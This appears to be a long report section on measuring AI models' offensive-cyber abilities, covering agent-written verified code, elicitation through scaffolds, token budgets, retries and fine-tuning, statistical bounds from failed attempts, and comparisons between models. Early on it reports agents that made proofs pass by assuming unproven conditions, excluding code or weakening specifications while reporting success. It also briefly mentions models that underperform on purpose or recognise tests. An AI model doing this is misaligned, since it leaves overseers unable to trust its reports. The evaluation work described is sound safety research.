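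Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used agents to write and verify nearly all of a collection of security software, about 78,000 lines of code. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. For one encryption scheme, the agents needed about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand, but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on one case. Most of the modules have only a weaker kind of proof, which rules out errors such as writing outside reserved memory but doesn't show that the program computes the right thing.

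In one module, an agent swapped two values in the code that calculates encryption keys. The code passed every proof because no specification covered the order of those values. The mistake became apparent only when the program failed to communicate with another implementation.

Developers may not need specialised AI to formally verify software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than purpose-built proof systems. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used two dedicated AI provers on cryptographic code already in production, so AI-written proofs extend beyond programs built for research.

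*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that deciding whether to rely on a proof has not become easier to the same degree. Checking the steps is automatic, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software, and concludes that people should now focus on the specifications.

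Agents sometimes make a proof succeed by weakening what it shows. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove certain conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned that, the agent excluded many pieces of code from the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents would change a specification to make the proof easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files.

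Near the end of their project, they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished, and it replied that one part was not. The theorem about recovering files after a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover the files a user had saved. An agent had recorded this in the design notes, but the notes were long and neither researcher had read them in full.

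## Getting a model's best performance before calling it unable

Most software comes with no proof, so evaluators have to test what a model can do to it. A model may fail because of how it was tested. Suppose evaluators ask a model to examine the library's website but run it in a scaffold that cannot send web requests. The model will find nothing, even if it would have detected the missing check within a minute of loading the page. An attacker who runs the same model in a scaffold that can send requests could find the flaw that afternoon.

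The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than changing the model version. The gap can come from refusals, missing tools, a weak scaffold, a small budget, too few attempts or a lack of further training. Evaluators can estimate the effect of each by changing it and rerunning the test. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network for outside evaluators, includes such experiments among the steps of an evaluation.

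### Refusals, bugs and the wrong kind of help

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a task scores zero however skilled it is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on a set of questions about biological threats before releasing it. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had trained further, partly to stop it refusing, beat the human experts' baseline. To avoid zeros caused by refusals, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy. Refusals don't affect every test, though; gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's cyber tests.

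Software bugs are harder to notice. An agent depends on many pieces of software, and AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that a bug in any of them can affect the model's ability to solve the task. A published pass rate doesn't reveal these bugs, so someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run. METR (2024) advises evaluators to use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold, then sort the remaining failures by whether better elicitation could fix them.

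Evaluators can also test the wrong kind of help. The American research institute RAND gave people AI tools for hacking tasks and found no statistically significant improvement. It then compared AI agents with humans in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), and concluded that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without expertise. The second study used newer models as well as agents, so the two results don't show how much of the change came from each.

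### Better scaffolds for the same model

The original CyberSecEval 2 test showed the model a program's source code and required an immediate answer, without letting it write out its reasoning or run anything. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero team, thought this was unrealistically difficult because human researchers form a guess, test it and try again. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model work the same way, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose sharply.

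They also gave the model more attempts without the new scaffold, so it is possible to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of retrying. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1 is full marks:

| Test and setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, original prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
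| Advanced memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, one attempt with the new scaffold did far better than 20 without it. On memory corruption, the scaffold made little difference to a single attempt, and most of the gain came from combining it with retries. The memory corruption scores are revised. Glazunov and Brand first measured 0.76, but then found that some of the problems had a much easier, unintended solution and removed it.

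A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. On its first attempt at memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the Naptime scaffold and 0.22 without it, and Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to use all the tools reliably. Wording also mattered. When they added a sentence telling the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 20-attempt score on buffer overflows rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Evaluators who give every model the same scaffold and prompt to be fair may therefore underestimate some of them.

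Later in 2024, the research group Palisade got a similar result with simpler methods. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a 95% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles at high-school level. Earlier studies had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. Palisade reached 95% by letting the model plan, giving it more tools and turns, and allowing it several attempts.

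Those percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and Palisade left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. But Palisade also tested GPT-4o in several setups on the same 85 puzzles. With a basic scaffold and one attempt, it solved 26. Ten attempts raised that to 43. With Palisade's improved scaffold and five attempts, it solved 79. Removing any one scaffold feature from Palisade's best agent reduced the number solved by at most eight, so the gain came from many small improvements.

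Some of the answers may have been in the training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. Memorization is still a poor explanation for the rise from 26 to 79, since GPT-4o had the same training data throughout.

The score rose steadily over five weeks of work. If Palisade had stopped after one week, it would have published a lower score in good faith.

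### Two contests open to outsiders

A single team may keep missing the same improvement, so in March 2025 Palisade invited outside teams to enter their own AI agents in two hacking competitions (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

The first, AI vs. Humans, offered 20 puzzles over 48 hours and $7,500 in prizes. All of them involved cryptography or working out how a program functions, and agents could solve them without connecting to another machine. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one puzzle, including six AI teams. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own plain agent would solve about half the puzzles, but that agent solved 14. Three outside agents solved 19 each, and a fourth solved 18.

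But Palisade's other entry, the commercial coding agent Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of puzzle, also solved 19. An in-house team could therefore have matched the best outsiders by trying one more product. More effort didn't guarantee a better score, since one outside team that solved 19 had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17 hours.

The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. An outside agent called CAI solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. Anyone who saw only Palisade's scores would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do in that competition.

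CAI's score was probably too low as well. It finished the several-day competition in 859th place, but *CAI* (2025), its developers' own account, says that they switched it off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. From the competition's results, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents could solve half of the challenges that took a typical human participant about an hour. That estimate might have been higher if CAI had kept running.

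The prize money was small compared with the cost of a professional evaluation, and the contests exposed weaknesses in Palisade's own agents. But the results depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited joined. Criminals and intelligence agencies have even less reason to show what they can do. Developers also most need to know a model's abilities before they release it, when a public contest would be hard to run.

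### Larger budgets

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed a model's score much. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published evidence that this had changed, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private test collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that condensed the earlier parts of a run.

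Both older and newer models did better with the larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more at the high end and made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

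AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If *S* is the success rate and *B* is the number of tokens allowed, then

*S ≈ a + b · log₂ B*

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount, *b*, to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each worth 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. It cannot continue forever, because no success rate exceeds 100%, but evaluators may run out of money before the model stops improving.

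At AISI's limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 per run on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and a few came close to $100. These are small sums for an attacker with one target. Evaluators pay much more because they need to run many tasks several times each.

AISI and Irregular acknowledge that they tested only cyber tasks and could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, although models of different ages behaved differently in the same type of scaffold. They also acknowledge that their samples were large enough to show that budgets matter but too small to give precise success rates, so the curves could shift with more runs.

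Later work supports the main finding for cyber tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. But on one software engineering benchmark, almost doubling an already large budget to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points.

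AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 32-step range, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to most resemble a serious attack. AISI measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

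A larger budget is probably the easiest way for an attacker to improve on an evaluator's result. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* notes that using one requires no particular technical skill.

### More attempts

A model that rarely succeeds may still be useful to someone who can afford to keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. In one of its challenges, where the flaw was misused cryptography, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 on average. In a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in about 4% of attempts at $40 each, or $965 per success.

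Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can retry as often as they like without anyone noticing. On a live system, a few failed logins may lock the account or alert the defenders. Irregular therefore considers its measure most useful for criminals who attack many targets and don't mind failing. For a state that has one closely watched target and fears discovery, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more.

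If there are no successes, the cost per success is undefined. Evaluators can calculate a confidence limit on the success rate, but it applies only to the setup they used.

### Further training

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also train it to be better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone did this. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as good as they could at capture-the-flag puzzles.

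The training made little difference. The model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error. It still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High.

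This is unusually good evidence for a claim of inability, because few attackers could train a model better than OpenAI can. But the training puzzles included no real zero-days, and the scaffolds were basic, even though other researchers had got better results from more elaborate ones. Wallace and colleagues also had no human scores for comparison. They expected a security professional could solve all five ranges but did not test this, so the ranges had no confirmed positive control.

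The model also managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues saw these as general weaknesses in how it worked as an agent, which more hacking practice would not correct. They may be right, but a better scaffold sometimes fixes such mistakes. More attempts would also have helped. The researchers estimated from the model's scores that it would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it could try each one 367 times.

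Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with very little money and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open-weight model, and limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The agent's success rate on 36 InterCode-CTF puzzles rose from 58% to over 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

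Spending $36 achieved more than OpenAI's best training partly because gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent, which left less to gain, and partly because the puzzles that Wei and colleagues used were much easier. Their biggest gain came from revising the prompt between attempts, which required no further training. Allowing more attempts or more turns also helped a great deal. The 58% is based on one attempt per puzzle, while the improved figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so an attacker who gets only one chance would gain less.

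Both studies used models that are now old. Their results suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume training is the largest source of underestimation, and should also try the changes that need fewer resources.

### When extra effort stops helping

Evaluators can't keep improving a setup forever. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and then publishing evidence that it has. That requires a definition of "stops rising". McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget tested, *L*, with the score at half that budget:

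*g = (y(L) − y(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2*

Here *y* is the percentage of attempts that have succeeded by a given budget, and *g* is the number of percentage points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept rising at the same rate. They count a *g* below 1 as a plateau. If a model scores 40.0% with 25 million tokens and 40.2% with 50 million, *g* is about 0.7, so the model has reached a plateau. If it scores 41% with 50 million instead, *g* is about 3.3, so it hasn't reached a plateau.

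This test is strict, and chance can easily change the result. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 in total, one success in the last doubling gives a *g* of about 0.9, which counts as a plateau, while two give about 1.9, which does not.

A plateau can also have different causes. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest of five models stopped improving before the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues think that the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

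A model's score sometimes plateaus because of the test setup. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on memory corruption after ten attempts and still 0.32 after 20, but with Naptime it reached 0.55. A plateau therefore shows only that more of the same effort no longer helps, and a different approach might still raise the score. A time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten the curve.

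AISI and Irregular suggest setting the token budget where the cost per success is lowest. With a very small budget, the model almost never succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. This is a sensible way to spend limited money, but it is less suited to finding the ceiling of a model's capabilities. The model may solve a few hard tasks only with a larger budget, which a wealthy attacker would be willing to pay for.

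Irregular also recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on each unsolved task, including any work on tools or help from people. A model's failure after $10,000 of effort is better evidence of inability than a failure after $2. Because prices fall, Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens as well.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving new tasks as its budget grows. It is also working on ways to predict from runs with small budgets how a model would do with large ones. If these predictions prove accurate, evaluators could estimate results for budgets too large for them to test, though only for the scaffolds they have.

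A model may also underperform on purpose or recognise that it is in a test, which weakens every bound based on behaviour alone.

Even a careful evaluation can go out of date without any change to the model. AISI's reasons for retesting a model include new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes some of the company's challenges as "previously unsolvable under our evaluation constraints" and now within reach, after both models and scaffolds improved.

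## Turning failed attempts into an upper bound

Suppose evaluators choose a task, build the best setup they can, and give a model twelve attempts, as many as AISI gave each of the two Astra models on Zero Energy. Unlike the Astra models, this model fails all twelve. Its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. A short calculation gives an upper bound on the true rate.

### The rule of three

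Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The larger *p* is, the less likely it is that every attempt fails. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit, *u*:

*(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

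Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. When *n* is large, *u* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report no complications after operating on more than 30 patients.

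For twelve failures, the exact limit is 22%. If the true success rate were that high, an attacker who made ten tries would succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.78^10). To show the rate is below 1%, evaluators would need 299 failures and no successes. These figures come from textbook arithmetic, not from any evaluator's published estimates.

| Failures, with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that ten more tries succeed at least once, at that limit |
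|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 22% | 92% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% |

If the true success rate equals the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out success by an attacker who makes many attempts, evaluators therefore need to make many more themselves. A full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000 for that one range.

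*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of prompts that test whether a model gives harmful answers. Seven are large enough to show that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%, but none is large enough to show that it is below 0.1%. StrongREJECT, for example, has 313 prompts. A model that gave a harmful answer once in a thousand times would have a 73% chance of giving none on the whole set.

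### What else the evaluators know

The formula uses only the number of failures, so it gives the same 22% for a leading model and for one that can barely write code. Drug regulators accept this kind of crude estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that their guidance calls for the rule of three when a side effect did not appear in trials, even though the result may overstate the true risk.

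Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, think statisticians should use what they already know. In their example, an old dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the old one. They instead start from a prior, a statement of what they believed before seeing the data. Their prior is that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, and they end up 95% sure that its rate is below 0.11%.

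Evaluators could base a prior on how similar models have done, but new models have repeatedly solved tasks that every earlier model failed, so the prior might be far too optimistic. The choice of prior matters most when there are few attempts. After ten failures, priors meant to express ignorance give 95% upper limits on the success rate ranging from almost zero to 24%. A developer could pick one that gives a low limit, which is a good reason to publish the rule-of-three figure as well.

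Using an upper limit as if it were a best estimate can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using a best estimate of that rate gave her a 5.3% chance. Similarly, a developer who used an upper limit as an older model's success rate would make a new model's improvement look smaller than it probably was.

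### When the attempts are not alike

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, that they take place under the conditions an attacker would face, and that the tasks are of the same kind as the attacker's. Cyber tests often break all three assumptions.

If a bug in the scaffold makes all twelve runs fail, the evaluators learn little more than they would from one run. A less obvious problem is that repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the model would do on others. Suppose a model fails 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Even if 15 attempts were always enough to reveal an ability, the evaluators have sampled only 20 tasks, so the model might be able to solve up to 14% of other tasks like these. Treating the 300 failures as independent would wrongly put its success rate below 1%.

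*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's statistical method for data grouped in this way. The method jointly estimates success rates for each task, each group of tasks and the whole test, so results on one task inform the estimates for similar ones. It is designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 results, where standard methods are unreliable. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging across all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. The AISI method puts overall performance about midway between the two scores, with an uncertainty range that spans both.

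Sharing information between tasks makes small samples more useful, but it also pulls unusual results towards the group's average. If a model is weak at most tasks and strong at one, the method may underestimate its ability at that one until there are enough results to show the difference. The method also needs a prior, so Winkler and colleagues' warning about small samples applies to it too.

Evaluators usually start every run from scratch, while an attacker can learn from failures. Wei and colleagues got their biggest gain from revising the prompt between attempts, so an attacker's tenth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. On a live network, later tries may instead be less likely to succeed, because defenders notice the early ones and close the route.

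An attacker also chooses the target. A model might succeed in 60% of its attempts against one company in a hundred and never succeed against the other 99. If evaluators pick a company at random for each attempt, the average success rate is 0.6%. They would have about a 55% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts, and might then report that the rate is below 3%. That would be true of the average, but a criminal who could recognise the weak company would probably get in on the first or second try.

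*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It warns that people may misuse these bounds as unconditional claims of safety. The bounds depend on assumptions that the audits do not test, and changing those assumptions can substantially change the number of attempts that an audit certifies as safe.

### When one success is enough

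The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Evaluators call the probability that a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts pass@*k*. A model with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300.

Pass@*k* for a whole test depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. Suppose a model averages 10% on ten tasks and gets ten tries at each. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it will solve between six and seven of them on average, but if it always solves one and never solves the others, it will solve only one. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) tested pass@*k* on simulated data and mathematics competitions, and found that its rankings of models are unstable when there are few attempts. The paper recommends publishing an uncertainty range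 for each model and calling one model better only when the ranges don't overlap.

Retries can turn a negligible success rate into a useful one. METR (2026) quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, which solved close to 0% of its problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. But retries only help if the successful attempt can be identified. METR also quotes a finding that, without an automatic check, common ways of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred attempts. Attackers often have an automatic check, because they can run a suspected exploit against their own copy of the software to see whether it works.

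A written report of a flaw takes more effort to check. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, without a scaffold or tools. In 8 of 100 runs, o3 found a flaw that Heelan already knew about, while 28 of its reports described flaws that did not exist. When Heelan gave it more code to read, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but its other reports from those runs included a real zero-day. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate on the known flaw would have seen it drop from 8% to 1% and missed the zero-day, which was the more important result.

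Heelan also gave the smaller task to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and to the older Sonnet 3.5, which found it in none. A model with a true success rate of about 3% could still fail 100 times in a row, so these results don't establish that the older model was worse.

### Cost per success as a bound

If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying will spend *C*/*p* on average to succeed once. On Irregular's cryptography challenge, the 1.7% success rate meant about $224 per success. If Irregular had made only twelve attempts, there was about an 81% chance that all of them would have failed, and the challenge might have seemed beyond the model's ability.

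When no attempt succeeds, Irregular notes that evaluators could still calculate a confidence interval. Replacing *p* with its upper limit gives the lowest average cost that is consistent with the failures:

*C / u ≈ n × C / 3*

The cost bound is about a third of what the evaluators spent on their attempts. If they spent $10,000 without a success, an attacker using the same setup would need to spend at least about $3,300 on average to succeed. If they spent only $2, the bound would be about 67 cents. A cost bound is easier to use than a success rate because evaluators can compare it with what a particular kind of attacker could afford. For example, many criminal groups could afford $3,300.

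Irregular treats a task that a model has never solved as a likely limit of its capability, and judges any success rate above zero by its cost. That distinction is unreliable in small samples. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 100 attempts in a row about 37% of the time, so one of two equally capable models can easily succeed once while the other never does.

The bound also depends on when evaluators stop each run. In Irregular's network challenge, the average run cost $40.18 but the average successful run cost $7.15, because failed runs continued until they reached the limit. An attacker who abandoned unpromising runs early might pay much less per success. Irregular recommends leaving a margin for attackers with better or cheaper methods.

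New models can change the cost abruptly. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Irregular found that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than with Sol, assuming the same price per token. A developer who had used Sol's costs to predict Astra's would have overestimated what an attacker needed to spend.

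### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test may contain a thousand prompts, while the public sends a popular model billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how a model will behave at that scale. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. That probability may be one in ten thousand for a prompt that seems to fail every time.

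They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. For each probability *p* they calculate a score:

*ψ = −ln(−ln p)*

The statistics of extreme events suggest that the highest score should rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

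Suppose, for example, that the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The line then predicts a success rate of about 0.6% for the best of 10,000 prompts and 2% for the best of 100,000. If the evaluators had tried each of the first 1,000 prompts only once, probably none would have looked dangerous.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used a small sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when going from 900 prompts to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sample sizes and models in their main comparison. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts were very far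 off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the best prompt would work more than half the time.

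Jones and colleagues did not test hacking or study attackers who adapt to the model's responses. Their forecasts assume that the public's prompts resemble the test prompts. The largest deployment they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of requests.

The method would be harder to apply to cyberattacks. An agent may write millions of tokens before it produces an exploit, and many different exploits could work, so evaluators can't calculate the probability of one fixed answer. They would have to repeat long runs to estimate each probability. If every run failed, all the estimates would be zero and evaluators would have no trend to extrapolate.

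*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure rare answers with fewer samples. The researchers alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 30,000 failures, with no successes, to show that a rate was below that level. But if no alteration makes the model produce a working exploit, the 500 samples will contain no successes from which to estimate the rate.

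Even for ordinary prompts, very rare behaviour is hard to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating public use becomes less informative as events get rarer. Deliberately searching for prompts that cause failures can find extreme cases but doesn't show how often they would occur.

### Errors that more runs cannot correct

All these calculations deal with sampling error, the difference between the success rate evaluators observe and the model's true rate in their setup. Elicitation error is the difference between that true rate and the rate the model could reach in the best setup available to an attacker. More runs reduce sampling error but not elicitation error.

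OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how large elicitation error can be. The release version scored zero on the biology questions only because it refused them. If evaluators had recorded 299 refusals, the formula would have put its success rate below 1%. That bound would have been correct for the release version but would not have held for an attacker who retrained the model, as OpenAI did.

People who review drug studies have to consider both kinds of error. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of a side effect, that supports an upper limit of about 0.1% on its rate only if the doctors would have noticed it.

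Evaluators with a fixed budget have to decide which error to reduce. With 300 runs, they could test one setup and, if every run fails, put the success rate in that setup below 1%. They could instead give ten setups 30 runs each. If every run failed, the upper bound for each setup would be almost 10%, but they would almost certainly see at least one success in any setup where the model's true success rate was 20%. Spreading the runs makes more sense when they have little reason to think that their first setup was the best, though the results still don't limit the success rate in setups they haven't tested.

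## Bounding a model by comparison with other models

When evaluators cannot set an absolute limit, developers sometimes make the relative claim that a new model is no more capable than one people can already use, so releasing it adds little risk. If a free model can already find the missing check on the library's website, for example, attackers gain almost nothing from a second free model that finds it too, even though they could break in using either one.

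### Why a comparison needs less evidence

Claiming that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one only requires a test that ranks the two correctly, while an absolute claim about its danger depends on how well test scores predict real attacks. Some errors also cancel out in a comparison. For example, a poor scaffold that halves both models' success rates understates their abilities but still shows which is stronger. If many people have used the older model for a year and attacks have not become more common, that is also evidence about real harm, which a laboratory test can't provide.

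Comparing two models cancels out measurement errors only if the errors affect both models equally. Newer models tend to gain more from large token budgets, so two models that tie on a small budget may score very differently on a large one.

Evaluators can also go wrong by testing the two models under different conditions. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, traces the disagreement to two causes. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. Other tests were nearly saturated. Both problems could have led people to wrongly infer similar abilities from accurately reported scores.

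Evaluators have sometimes underestimated the older model. Suppose a weak test put it below a developer's threshold when it was actually above. A new model that only matches it adds little risk, but the developer would wrongly conclude that the new model is below the threshold too. Small increases also accumulate. If each release scores three percentage points higher than the last, a difference many tests are too small to detect, ten releases add 30 points without anyone reporting a rise.

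### Kimi K3 and its comparison models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have held the parameters back. TechInformed reports that the company has since published them.

The institutes compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and a group of leading American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the American models step 28.5.

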